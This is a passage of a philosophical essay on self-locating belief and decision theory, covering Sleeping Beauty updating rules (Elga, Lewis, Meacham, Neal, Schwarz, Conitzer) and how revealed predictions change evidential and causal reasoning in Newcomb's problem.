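If you can't ask Omega, you can treat the protocol as one more thing you are uncertain about. Suppose a thirder gives probability *q* to Omega speaking to every copy and 1 − *q* to Omega speaking to one random copy in each world. After "I am speaking to you", the weight on H1 is still 1/2, and T1 and T2 each have a weight of (1 + q)/4. The credence in heads is therefore

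1/(2 + q).

If the two protocols are equally likely beforehand, the answer is 0.4. Averaging the two answers, 1/3 and 1/2, would give about 0.417, which is slightly too high because Omega speaks to more copies under the first protocol. Hearing from Omega therefore raises the first protocol's probability from 1/2 to 3/5 (own arithmetic).

With only two tails copies, the answer stays between 1/3 and 1/2 whatever the value of *q*. With *N* tails copies, the formula becomes 1/(2 + q(N − 1)), and the answer can depend heavily on *q*. Suppose there are a million tails copies and you are certain that Omega speaks to one copy in each world. Your credence in heads is 1/2. If you instead allow a one-in-a-million chance that Omega speaks to everyone, your credence falls to about 1/3. If the two protocols are equally likely, it is about two in a million (own arithmetic). A thirder therefore needs to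 know the probability of an unlikely protocol very precisely, and it's hard to see how they could.

If we also allow protocols on which Omega speaks only on heads, or only on tails, suitable weights on the protocols can produce any credence in heads from 0 to 1. *Safe Probability* (2016) concludes from this kind of problem that you should never condition on an isolated event without knowing whether the alternatives to it overlap. Taken literally, that would stop you from learning much from most of what people tell you. A less drastic approach is to look for responses that do well under any protocol, and *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for cases where the mechanism that selects the message is unknown.

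Sometimes the best act is the same under every protocol you take seriously, even though the probabilities differ. In Monty Hall, let *p* be the chance that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind your door. Once he opens it, the chance that the car is behind your door is p/(1 + p), which is at most 1/2, so switching is never worse than staying (own arithmetic). *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) finds that always switching has the best worst case, whichever door he opens. But this relies on his always opening a door with a goat. If he offered the switch only to people who had picked the car, everyone who switched would lose.

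The answer to the calculator puzzle is also fairly robust. Writing what the other display shows gains 49 percentage points if Omega visits only people whose display shows "even", makes no difference if Omega visits at random, and loses one point if Omega visits only people whose calculator is right. If you consider only these three protocols, writing "even" is better only if you think the third is more than 49 times as likely as the first (own arithmetic).

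## When a copy is ruled out, what should happen to the weights of the others?

Suppose Omega tells every copy its number, which matches its room, and you hear "you are copy one." That excludes T2 and leaves H1 and T1. The protocol causes no trouble this time, because copies in different rooms always hear different messages. Philosophers still disagree about how likely heads is now.

Most of the arguments concern Sleeping Beauty, who goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday whichever way a coin falls. On tails she also wakes on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Learning that it is Monday corresponds to learning that you are copy one. Elga argues for thirding in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), and David Lewis defended halfing in a 2001 reply. Both delete the excluded possibility and rescale the rest. Meacham proposes a different rule for halfers, *compartmentalized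 conditionalization*, in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* (2008).

| Rule | Heads before | Heads after | H1 : T1 before | H1 : T1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding with deletion (Elga) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Halfing with deletion (Lewis) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 |
| Compartmentalized conditionalization (Meacham) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

Only Meacham's rule changes the ratio of H1 to T1. It updates the worlds first, deleting a world only if nobody in it has your evidence. It then divides each remaining world's credence among the copies you might still be, in proportion to their prior weights. Someone hears "copy one" whether the coin lands heads or tails, so both worlds remain and keep a credence of 1/2 each. T2's weight of 1/4 therefore goes to T1.

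The rules diverge further as the number of copies grows. With *N* copies on tails, learning that they are copy one moves a thirder's credence in heads from 1/(N + 1) to 1/2 and Lewis's halfer's from 1/2 to N/(N + 1), while Meacham's stays at 1/2 (own arithmetic). If *N* is a million, Lewis's halfer becomes almost certain of heads, by the same reasoning that the Doomsday argument applies to human history.

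### Three claims that can't all be true

Three appealing claims conflict if T2 has any weight: heads has probability 1/2 when you wake up, it still has probability 1/2 once you know you are copy one, and you should get from the first credence to the second by deleting T2. T2 is a tails possibility, so deleting it makes heads more likely. Each rule in the table gives up one of these claims.

Elga rejects a credence of 1/2 in heads on waking, working backwards from what Beauty should believe once she learns that it is Monday. The experimenters could wake her on Monday first and toss the coin that night, since they need the result only to decide about Tuesday. The order shouldn't affect what she believes. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads is her credence that a fair coin yet to be tossed will land heads, which should be 1/2. So heads-and-Monday (H1) and tails-and-Monday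 (T1) must have had equal weight before she learned the day.

The other step compares T1 with T2. If Beauty learned that the coin fell tails, she would know everything about the world except which day it was, and the two days would feel the same. Elga says that even a very restricted principle of indifference requires her to give them equal credence. Together, the two steps give all three possibilities equal weight, so heads has probability 1/3 when she wakes.

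The same argument works for the copies. Omega could make and wake the copy in Room 1, and only then toss the coin to decide whether to make another for Room 2.

Elga admits that this is an unusual change of belief. Beauty's credence in heads goes from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, though she has learned nothing that rules out a possible world and her reasoning has not lapsed. Elga attributes the change to Beauty's location in time, which is now relevant to how the coin landed. Heads has probability 1/2 if today is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her credence is the average of these, weighted by how likely each day is. Elga accepts that this contradicts Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, under which you should already hold any credence you are sure you will rationally hold tomorrow.

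Lewis starts instead from the halfer's claim that waking gives Beauty no new evidence about the coin, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. If she then learns that it is Monday, deleting T2 raises that credence to 2/3. In Elga's version, the coin is tossed on Monday night, so she is now 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads on a toss that hasn't happened yet.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, calls this ridiculous. By then Beauty has no more relevant information than any other well-rested person asked to predict a coin toss. It shouldn't matter that the toss will decide whether she later loses a memory. This seems the most serious objection to Lewis's rule, and it gets stronger with a million possible wakings, because she would then be almost certain how the coin would land.

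### Keeping belief in worlds steady

Meacham keeps both halves and gives up deletion, mainly because of an ordinary case. When you watch an accurate clock change from 9:00 to 9:01, you go from being certain that it is 9:00 to being certain that it is 9:01. Conditionalization can't produce this change, because it never gives weight to a possibility that had none.

One remedy is to keep a fixed measure, the credences you ought to have if you had no evidence, which Meacham calls your *hypothetical priors*. At each moment you apply your current evidence to this measure afresh, so a possibility you excluded earlier can come back.

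You could delete centred possibilities, as Elga and Lewis do, but Meacham points out that this rule constrains your credences too little. Suppose that at 9:00 you give equal credence to two worlds, A and B, with one possible position in each. A minute later, both positions have been replaced by new ones, A-at-9:01 and B-at-9:01. The rule doesn't require the new positions to have equal priors, so your confidence in A could jump from 1/2 to 9/10 just because a minute has passed. Compartmentalized conditionalization prevents this because it gives each world a fixed prior, and learning that it is 9:01 rules out neither world.

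This is a good reason to keep belief in worlds steady as time passes, but it doesn't show that belief should also stay steady when you learn which copy you are. Elga and Lewis can add a principle that ties the weight of each later position to the weight of the one before it, and Meacham concedes that this would solve the problem with the clock. The remaining complaint is that their accounts need a larger and more contrived addition.

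Meacham also argues that the thirder's view has skeptical consequences. Suppose you give one chance in a million to the hypothesis that machines keep making brains in vats with exactly your experiences. If you are a thirder, each new brain adds weight to that hypothesis. After a million brains the odds are about even, and after a billion you should be 99.9% confident in the hypothesis (own arithmetic) and almost certain that you are one of the brains.

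Lewis's halfer has the opposite problem. In Meacham's example, an enemy who always carries out her threats says she will create many such brains overnight and then destroy them. Creating them doesn't change your credence that she is doing it, but spreads that credence over many candidates for who you are. Destroying them deletes all but one of those candidates, along with their shares of the credence. If you go to bed 99% sure that she will make and destroy 9,999 brains, you wake up about 99% sure that she didn't (own arithmetic).

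Under compartmentalized conditionalization, neither story changes your credence in the worlds. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom, 2006) defends a "hybrid" model that also gives heads a probability of 1/2 before and after Beauty learns the day. Neal describes the model as changing her reference class when she learns it.

### Copies that notice different things

Meacham's rule keeps heads at 1/2 on waking only if the copies have the same evidence. In an example from Meacham, if the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes in a black room on Monday and a white room on Tuesday. If it lands heads, a second coin decides the color of the room in which she wakes on Monday. Before opening her eyes, she gives heads 1/2. Seeing that the room is black then removes half the weight of heads, since on heads the room might have been white, but none of the weight of tails, since a tails world always contains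 a black room. Her credence in heads falls to 1/3, as it would have if she had seen white.

Meacham replies that such results matter less when they concern people in outlandish situations than when they push people like us towards skepticism. But small differences are hard to avoid in any version of the experiment. Neal imagines a fly that crawls up the wall on one day and down it on the other. Beauty's heart rate and blood sugar will also differ, and they will affect her thoughts at least slightly.

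Neal builds a general method, *full non-indexical conditioning* (FNC), on these details. You condition on the fact that someone has all of your exact memories and experiences, but not on the fact that this person is you.

Suppose each copy independently has probability ε of having exactly your experiences. On heads, the probability that someone has them is ε. On tails there are two chances, so it is 1 − (1 − ε)², or 2ε − ε². Your credence in heads is therefore

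ε/(ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1/(3 − ε).

If the copies are certain to have the same experiences, ε is 1 and the answer is 1/2. If the only difference is a fly that is equally likely to go up or down, the answer is 2/5. For a realistic stream of experience, ε is tiny and the answer is almost exactly 1/3. Hearing "copy one" makes the answer 1/2 in every case, because each world has exactly one copy in Room 1 (own arithmetic).

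Neal's FNC and Meacham's compartmentalized conditionalization delete the same worlds, those in which nobody has your evidence. They give different numbers in Sleeping Beauty only because Neal describes the experiences in more detail. Someone who followed Meacham's rule but took account of the fly, the heart rate and everything else would assign heads a probability very close to 1/3. These details have nothing to do with the coin, so it is hard to see why they should decide between 1/2 and 1/3.

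As the blog post *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* points out, you can also predict which way your credence will move if you follow FNC. If the two copies start out identical, your credence in heads is 1/2 at first and falls towards 1/3 as their experiences diverge. Your later credences therefore don't average to your present one.

Without duplicates there is no drift, and thirding amounts to ordinary Bayesian updating on the fact that you exist. If a theory has prior probability p, and you exist with probability q if it is true, the Self-Indication Assumption multiplies p by q and rescales. An outsider who asked whether you existed and heard "yes" would update the same way.

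Neal gives an example without copies or memory loss. A sailor visits two ports and knows a woman in each who wants a child with him. He tosses a coin. On tails he has a child with each woman. On heads he has only one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't yet read. You are his child, and you don't know whether you have a half-sibling. Your birth had probability 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so your credence in heads should be 1/3. If you learn that the guidebook lists your city first, your birth was certain either way, and your credence becomes 1/2. The thirder gives the same two credences. Neal adds that your mother, who existed all along, should have no doubts about this reasoning.

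The analogy depends on the outsider's protocol. An outsider who picked one of the sailor's actual children at random would have found a child whichever way the coin fell, so would keep the probability of heads at 1/2. A halfer can say that your existence is more like being the child this outsider found.

Neal also argues against halfers by giving Beauty a companion, the Prince, who sleeps beside her and wakes on both days however the coin lands. His memory of Monday is erased before Tuesday. When he wakes and sees that she is awake too, his credence in heads should be 1/3, because she was certain to be awake on tails but had only an even chance on heads. They have the same information and can discuss it, so it would be strange for her to insist on 1/2. If both learn that it is Monday, the Prince moves to 1/2 (own arithmetic), while Lewis's Beauty moves to 2/3. She could agree with him by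 including his wakings in her reference class, but both would then start at 2/5, an answer that almost nobody favours.

### Conitzer's two coins

*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) gives the most direct test of Meacham's way of reweighting. The "Halfer Rule" is the part of compartmentalized conditionalization that deals with worlds. Under this rule, you delete the worlds that your evidence rules out and keep the ratios among the rest.

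In this version, the experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday however they land, and as usual forgets Monday before she wakes on Tuesday. The experimenters show her the result of coin one on Monday and coin two on Tuesday, but she can't tell the coins apart, so she doesn't learn the day. Each column below is a world with prior probability 1/4.

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
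|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she sees on Monday | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails |
| What she sees on Tuesday | Heads | Tails | Heads | Tails |

Suppose Beauty wakes and sees heads. Under the Halfer Rule, she deletes TT and gives the other three worlds 1/3 each. The coins match only in HH, so her confidence that they landed the same way is 1/3. By symmetry, it would also be 1/3 if she had seen tails.

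Conitzer argues that the answer should obviously be 1/2, because the result of one fair coin gives no evidence about whether another coin matches it. Beauty's credence in a match was 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew that it would be 1/3 on Monday and Tuesday. She also knows that if the experimenters later tell her the day, the rule will return her credence to 1/2 whichever day it is, even though she neither sleeps nor forgets anything between seeing the coin and hearing the day. Her credences also fail the averaging test for updating by deletion, since any weighted average of 1/3 and 1/3 is 1/3, not 1/2.

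The mistake comes from deleting only whole worlds. Beauty sees heads on two days in HH, but on only one day each in HT and TH. If you give equal weight to all eight combinations of world and day and delete those in which she sees tails, two of the four that remain are in HH, so the credence in a match is 1/2. Thirding and halfing with deletion both give this answer, because each world contains two wakings (own arithmetic).

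Conitzer's suggested repair for halfers amounts to the same thing. Beauty should treat her present waking as a random draw from all her wakings in the actual world. She was then certain to see heads in HH but had only an even chance of seeing it in HT or TH. Bayes' rule gives HH a probability of

(1/4)/(1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2.

A drawback of the repaired rule is that what Beauty believes on seeing heads depends on whether the experimenters would have woken her to see tails. Suppose they let her sleep through any day whose coin landed tails. Whenever she wakes, that day's coin must have landed heads, so she has the same evidence about it as before. But HT and TH now contain only one waking each, and she was certain to see heads at it, so the repaired rule gives HH, HT and TH 1/3 each. A thirder gives HH 1/2 in both versions.

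Conitzer also cites a case from John Pittard in which the repaired rule gives two people with the same information different credences. Pittard accepts the result and holds that such people can reasonably disagree. A defender of the original rule could reply, as Meacham does about the painted rooms, that strange experiments tell us little about ordinary belief. That would excuse the answer of 1/3 without explaining why seeing a fair coin should make a match less likely.

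### A lever that changes the odds of a past toss

Halfing with deletion gives the right answer for the two coins, but it makes your credence depend on how many other people there are. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* shows how this lets you change the probability of a past event.

Adapted to the running example, it works as follows. You have heard that you are copy one, so as a halfer who deletes T2 you give heads 2/3. In front of you is a lever. If the coin fell heads, pulling it will make *M* more copies. If the coin fell tails, pulling it will do nothing. The new copies count among the people in the heads world, so the world's weight of 1/2 now has to stretch over M + 1 people. Your own share falls to 1/(2(M + 1)), while T1 stays at 1/4. Your credence in heads becomes

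2/(M + 3).

With one extra copy this is 1/2, and with 97 it is 2% (own arithmetic). The coin fell before you woke up, so pulling the lever can't change how it landed. But if you hope it landed tails, you can make yourself almost certain that it did by pulling the lever. A thirder can't do this, because H1 keeps its full weight however many others are added.

One reader of the post, who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, was used to being accused of believing in backward causation and found this objection no more troubling. Another first said that the odds change because you learn something about how many copies there are. The reply was that this isn't an independent fact, since you decide whether to pull the lever. The second reader then withdrew the argument and proposed a reference class that leaves out copies made later, so the lever has no effect. That works, but it means choosing the class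 to get the desired answer.

The post raises a related difficulty for thirders. Omega tosses a coin and duplicates you immediately if it lands tails, or after a minute if it lands heads. During that minute there are two of you on tails and only one on heads, so a thirder gives tails a credence of 2/3. After the minute there are two of you either way, so the credence returns to 1/2, and the thirder can predict this change.

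One commenter replied that you lose information when someone duplicates you, because you used to know that you weren't the duplicate. Belief can change predictably when you expect to lose information. The post's author answered that the duplicates remember everything the original knew, and can reason from that earlier position. The predictable change in belief seems a smaller problem than the one with the lever, since the thirder can foresee the change but can't choose its direction.

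### Updating when one person becomes several

The three possibilities you face on waking are all new, because last night you weren't in any room and you knew you were the original. Before asking what to delete, you need a way to get from last night's weights to this morning's. Meacham (2010) argues in *Unravelling the Tangled Web* that extending conditionalization to self-locating belief is difficult partly because three separate issues get mixed up with it. One is what makes a later person the continuation of an earlier one. Meacham proposes addressing each issue separately first.

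Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, starts from a rule called *shifted conditionalization*. You first move the weight of each old possibility to its successor, the situation it will have turned into by the time you update. Then you delete the successors that your new evidence excludes. As the clock changes, for example, the weight on A-at-9:00 moves to A-at-9:01. In symbols,

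new credence in A = old credence in A⁺ given E⁺,

where E is the new evidence and the plus sign means "will be true after the update".

The argument for this rule is based on accuracy. If every possibility has exactly one successor, shifted conditionalization has the highest expected accuracy, calculated from your earlier credences, of all the ways you could respond to what you might learn. This holds for any suitable measure of how close credences come to the truth.

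If Beauty applies the rule as she goes from Sunday to Monday, she becomes certain that it is Monday and gives heads a probability of 1/2. Schwarz calls this *steadfast halfing*. It satisfies all three of the tempting claims, because T2 has no weight to delete. Schwarz rejects it because, if the coin lands tails, it would also make her certain on Tuesday that it was Monday. On tails, Beauty's Sunday state has two successors, and both should count when judging how accurate her new beliefs would be.

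If you average the accuracy of the two successors, each gets a weight of 1/4, and the best credence in heads is 1/2. If you add their accuracies instead, each gets a weight of 1/2, and the best credence in heads is 1/3. These are, respectively, the halfer's and thirder's weights from the original table.

Either way, no one splits between waking and hearing Omega's message. Each copy has one successor, so the weights carry over and the message deletes T2. Schwarz, who prefers averaging, therefore agrees with Lewis that heads rises to 2/3. You can check this with squared error. Let *p* be your credence in heads after hearing "copy one". With the halfer's weights, the expected error is

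(1/2)(1 − p)² + (1/4)p².

This is lowest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 1/6. At Meacham's value of 1/2 it is 3/16, so a halfer who accepts this standard has a reason to delete. With the thirder's equal weights, the best value of *p* is 1/2 (own arithmetic).

Schwarz supports averaging accuracy across copies with a case close to that of Omega's copies. While Fred sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body and rebuilds it on one moon. If a coin lands tails, it also builds a second Fred on another moon. Adding up the copies' accuracy instead of averaging it would raise Fred's credence in tails to 2/3 when he wakes. By the same reasoning, someone undecided about the Everett interpretation, on which people constantly split, would become increasingly confident in it just by staying alive. This result resembles Meacham's complaint about brains in vats, and thirders have to accept the result or explain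 it away.

Another argument against adding up the copies' accuracy scores is less convincing. If the scores are positive, adding them up implies that splitting into many people with very inaccurate beliefs is better than remaining one person with accurate beliefs. But that is a problem only when you compare different numbers of copies. Once the number in each world is fixed, adding up the scores gives every copy the full weight of its world.

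Schwarz nevertheless thinks that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3. Before she takes into account that she is awake, there are four equally likely combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. Being awake rules out heads on Tuesday and leaves the other three equally likely. Schwarz thinks thirders are answering what her present evidence supports, while halfers are answering how her earlier beliefs should develop. Schwarz doesn't think belief should always match present evidence, and so remains a halfer.

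Thirding still has defenders. Schwarz points to Joel Pust, who argued in 2023 that credence in heads should be 1/2 given that it is Monday. Pust derives this from principles about inferring credences from known probabilities. Schwarz also cites work by Bradley, by Michael Titelbaum, and by Tim Button, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre on the highly counterintuitive results of rules like Meacham's.

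The evidential argument for 1/3 is weaker for copies than for Beauty. If the coin lands heads, Beauty still exists on Tuesday, asleep, so her waking rules out a fourth possibility. But if Fred's coin lands heads, Room 2 is empty and he has no second body, so there is no such possibility to rule out. Schwarz therefore says that Fred's evidence arguably gives heads a probability of 1/2 when he wakes up.

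## How does a revealed prediction change the causal and evidential calculations?

Thirders and halfers assign the same weights when no world contains more than one of you. The example here is again the Omega that is right 99% of the time, with even odds on what you will do. We assume that it predicts without running a copy of you, because otherwise you might be that copy, which is a different problem. The table gives the joint measure over your act and the contents of the opaque box, with payoffs in brackets.

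| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | 0.495 ($1,000,000) | 0.005 ($0) |
| You take both boxes | 0.005 ($1,001,000) | 0.495 ($1,000) |

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, works through the sums for a predictor of this accuracy. An evidential reasoner weights each payoff by its probability given the act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
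- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

A causal reasoner uses the same probability of a full box for both acts. With the weights in the table, that probability is 1/2, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability is.

The assumption that you are equally likely to one-box or two-box doesn't affect either recommendation. If you start out 90% sure that you will one-box, the causal values rise to $892,000 for one-boxing and $893,000 for two-boxing, and the evidential values stay the same (own arithmetic).

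### Two ways to suppose an act

To evaluate an act, you suppose that you perform it. Supposing that you take one box excludes the bottom row of the table, which has half the total weight. As with a message from Omega, the question is then what should happen to the possibilities that remain, which here are those in the top row.

To suppose one-boxing, an evidential reasoner deletes the bottom row and rescales. The top row keeps its ratio of 99:1, so the box is 99% likely to be full. A causal reasoner can instead reweight by imaging, which moves the weight of each excluded possibility to the nearest surviving one, here the one with the same contents and a different act. The 0.005 on "full, both boxes" moves to "full, one box", and the 0.495 on "empty, both boxes" moves to "empty, one box". Each surviving possibility now has a weight of 0.5, so the ratio of full to empty changes from 99:1 to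 1:1.

Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* presents the causal theories of Lewis, Joyce and several others in this form. These theories differ in where they send each world's weight. Lewis's theory, in effect, divides it among the outcomes that the act would have had a chance of producing in that world, in proportion to those chances.

Imaging fails the averaging test for learning by deletion. Before you suppose anything, your act and the box's contents match with probability 0.99. After you image on either act, they match with probability 0.5, and any average of those two values is 0.5, not 0.99 (own arithmetic). A causal reasoner can reply that supposing isn't learning. Once you have actually taken one box, you should condition on that and become 99% sure that the box is full, whereas imaging is meant for working out what would happen if you took it.

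Gallow also shows that you can do the causal calculation without changing the weights. You work out what the act would get you in each of the four possibilities, then average the results using the original weights. One-boxing would get you $1,000,000 in both "full" possibilities and nothing in both "empty" ones, which again averages to $500,000. As with belief and concern, you can make the adjustment in either the weights or the values.

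One of Gallow's examples isolates the disagreement. You may take the left box or the right box, and they have the same contents. If a predictor you are certain is accurate foresaw "left", both contain $100, and if it foresaw "right", both contain $10. Taking the left box would indicate that both contain $100, so an evidential reasoner would pay up to $90 to take it. Under imaging, the two choices are worth the same. Gallow asks you to imagine watching a friend choose when you can see inside the boxes. Whatever you see, paying for the left box looks like a waste of money. According to Gallow, your friend can control what it is reasonable to believe about the boxes and mistakes this for control over what is in them.

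### Omega shows you a full box

Suppose Omega opens the box and shows you the million before you choose. You now know as much as the onlooker in Gallow's example. Deletion removes the right-hand column of the table. The box is full in both remaining possibilities, so your act is no longer evidence about its contents. One-boxing gets you $1,000,000 and two-boxing gets you $1,001,000. The evidential reasoner now takes both boxes, as the causal reasoner already did.

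The effect of revealing the prediction depends on what Omega was predicting. In the usual transparent version of the problem, Omega fills the box if it predicts that you would take only that box on seeing it full. Omega can't just predict how many boxes you will take, because some people would make any such prediction false. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes someone who takes only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Whatever Omega predicts, this person sees the resulting contents and does the opposite.

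Suppose that Omega fills the box for 99% of the people who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full, and for 1% of those who would take it. Anyone who sees an empty box takes both. The two policies are then worth (own arithmetic):

- One box if full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- Both boxes if full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An evidential reasoner who updates by deletion therefore expects $990,000 if the box is opaque but only $11,000 if it is transparent, and should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing what is in the box. A causal reasoner expects $11,000 in either case and has no such reason to avoid looking.

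Now suppose that Omega predicted what you would do if you could not see the contents, and then showed you the box. If you would have one-boxed without seeing them, the policy of taking both boxes once you see them is worth $991,000, against $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 when the box is full (own arithmetic). Deletion gives the better policy here. The best policy on seeing a full box can therefore depend on whether what you do on seeing it influenced the prediction.

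Neal notes that supporters of both evidential and causal decision theory widely regard two-boxing as rational when the boxes are transparent, and names Yudkowsky and Soares (2018) among those who reject both theories and would take one box. Two-boxing here is more awkward for the evidential reasoner, who one-boxes before the box is opened while knowing that finding it either full or empty would be a reason to take both. The usual defense is that the act is still evidence while the contents are hidden. That makes the position consistent, but the reason for one-boxing then depends on not knowing what the box contains. Someone who wants to one-box after seeing the million must still give weight to the possibility of an empty box, and doing so is the argument for following the ex ante policy.

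### A hint is different from full disclosure

Suppose the box stays closed but has a lamp on top. The lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the box is full and 0.1 if it is empty. Omega has predicted the choice you will make with the lamp in view and is still right 99% of the time. Now suppose the lamp lights.

Your credence in "full" rises from 0.5 to 0.9. By Jeffrey's rule, with "full" and "empty" as the cells, a full box still goes with one-boxing by 99 to 1, and an empty box with two-boxing by 99 to 1. The new joint measure is (own arithmetic):

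| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | 0.891 | 0.001 |
| You take both boxes | 0.009 | 0.099 |

Given one-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.891/0.892, so one-boxing is worth $998,879. Given two-boxing, it is full with probability 0.009/0.108, or 1/12, so two-boxing is worth $84,333. Evidential reasoning therefore still favors one-boxing, even though you are now 90% sure that the million is there. A causal reasoner still gains $1,000 by two-boxing.

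These calculations assume that the lamp gives evidence about your act only through what it indicates about the contents of the box. This is the rigidity condition for Jeffrey's rule. It would fail if, for example, the lamp also lit more often for people with some trait that makes them two-box.

A brighter or more reliable lamp changes the evidential values as follows (own arithmetic).

| Credence that the box is full | One box | Both boxes |
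|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.9 | $998,879 | $84,333 |
| 0.999 | $999,990 | $910,836 |
| 0.9999 | $999,999 | $991,196 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The evidential reasoner switches to two-boxing only when the credence passes about 0.99999. If you take both boxes, the odds before the hint are 99 to 1 that the box is empty. Taking the extra $1,000 is worthwhile only if the chance of an empty box is below about one in a thousand, so the hint has to shift the odds to roughly 999 to 1 that the box is full. To do that, the hint must be about 99,000 times as likely to appear with a full box as with an empty one.

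This makes the evidential verdict on transparent boxes surprisingly sensitive to small doubts about what you see. Suppose you see the million but allow one chance in 10,000 that the box is really empty. By the table, one-boxing is still better by almost $9,000. If you then imagine taking both boxes, either Omega predicted wrongly or you misperceived the box, and both are unlikely. You will conclude that Omega was wrong only if you are nearly certain of what you see. The assumption that Omega tells the truth, or that you can see a million dollars when it is in front of you, is usually made to keep the problem simple, but it determines which choice an evidential reasoner makes.

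### Hints about how Omega made its prediction

Neal doubts that anyone could predict people almost perfectly without simulating their thoughts, so a predictor that is right 99% of the time and runs no copy of you may be an idealization. But evidential and causal reasoning also conflict when the predictor is much less accurate. Neal shows how such a predictor could sort people into groups and use ordinary statistics.

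In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% would. Omega predicts one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large one, which makes it right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. If you don't know your group, one-boxing is evidence that you are in the small one, and the evidential values are $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both (own arithmetic).

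Suppose Omega tells you which group you are in, and you know how it treats each group. In the small group, the box is certain to be full. In the large group, it is full with probability 0.139 whatever you do, so one-boxing is worth $139,000 and two-boxing $140,000 (own arithmetic). An evidential reasoner takes both boxes in either case, even though Omega has not said what is in the box.

Neal finds that the same thing happens by accident in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger that makes fun of two-boxers. An oracle named Cassandra asks a student only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, which she is. Her classmates have just jeered at someone for taking one box. Neal points out that she can infer from their reaction that Cassandra will have left the opaque box empty. She can't learn anything more from her own choice, so the boxes might as well be transparent.

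Knowing your group doesn't always have this effect. If you know the sizes of the groups but have little idea how often people in each one-box, your own choice is evidence about people like you, and so about what Omega predicted. Neal calculates an example in which Omega is right 70% of the time overall and the groups again contain 80% and 20% of people. Someone in the large group should think Omega has about a 72% chance of being right about them, and someone in the small group about 63%. These figures are the same whether the person one-boxes or two-boxes, so evidential reasoning still favors one box.

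Neal hopes that such concrete cases will persuade everyone that two-boxing is right whenever the predictor works like this. The cases do remove the suspicion that the predictor has some mysterious power. But an evidential reasoner can accept every number in them and reply that your choice is informative precisely because you don't know your group.

The examples also show that your credence in a full box doesn't determine the evidential values. The three hints below all leave that credence at 0.9 (own arithmetic).

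| Source of the hint | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A lamp that responds to the contents | $998,879 | $84,333 |
| A friend who says that you usually end up one-boxing | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Learning that Omega predicts one-boxing for a random 90% of your group | $900,000 | $901,000 |

The friend's remark makes it more likely that you will one-box, but doesn't change the probability that the box is full given each act. Learning how Omega treats your group makes the contents independent of your act. In all three cases, a causal reasoner values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $901,000, so they don't need to know where the hint came from.

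### News from the future

So far Omega has based its predictions on evidence available before you choose. It might instead have *foreknowledge*, which Gallow defines as knowledge of the future caused by the future events themselves. Lewis thought such cases were much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem.

Suppose Omega says, "My prediction about you is correct." This deletes the two possibilities in which your act and the box's contents don't match. The evidential values are now $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. The causal values stay at $500,000 and $501,000 (own arithmetic). Imaging on two-boxing moves the weight on "full, one box" to "full, both boxes", so half the weight behind the $501,000 is on an outcome Omega has just excluded.

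Gallow defends this way of reasoning with a case about Christmas presents. Either your gift or your sister's contains a toy, and the other contains coal. You have a sticker to put on one of them, and an oracle tells you that the gift you put it on will contain the toy. An evidential reasoner puts the sticker on their own gift. Gallow thinks that if you are going to do this and your gift has the toy, then if you had put the sticker on your sister's gift instead, it would have been on the coal, and the oracle would not have made that prediction. The sticker can't move the toy, so if the toy is all you care about, you have no reason to put the sticker on one gift rather than the other.

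The reasoning is harder to accept when the prediction comes from the future. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne, 2024) discusses a case in which the machine that fills the box receives an accurate record of how many boxes you end up taking. You know that the million is there if and only if you take one box. If you decide to take both, you could get the million only by failing to do so, perhaps because an accident leaves you with one box. Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that two-boxing is still intelligible, since you would at least have tried for everything on offer. They accept that a causal reasoner could also one-box, because successfully taking both boxes would cause the machine to leave one of them empty. The argument for one-boxing seems much better, because the contents in this case do depend on what you do.

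Price uses foreknowledge to argue that Lewis's views conflict. In his example, you can bet on a coin you know is fair. A correct bet on heads wins $100, and a correct bet on tails wins $50, so heads looks better. Then someone who can see the future tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Your expected winnings are now $1 for heads and $49.50 for tails. Lewis held that this kind of evidence should override what you know about the chances, and that view favors tails.

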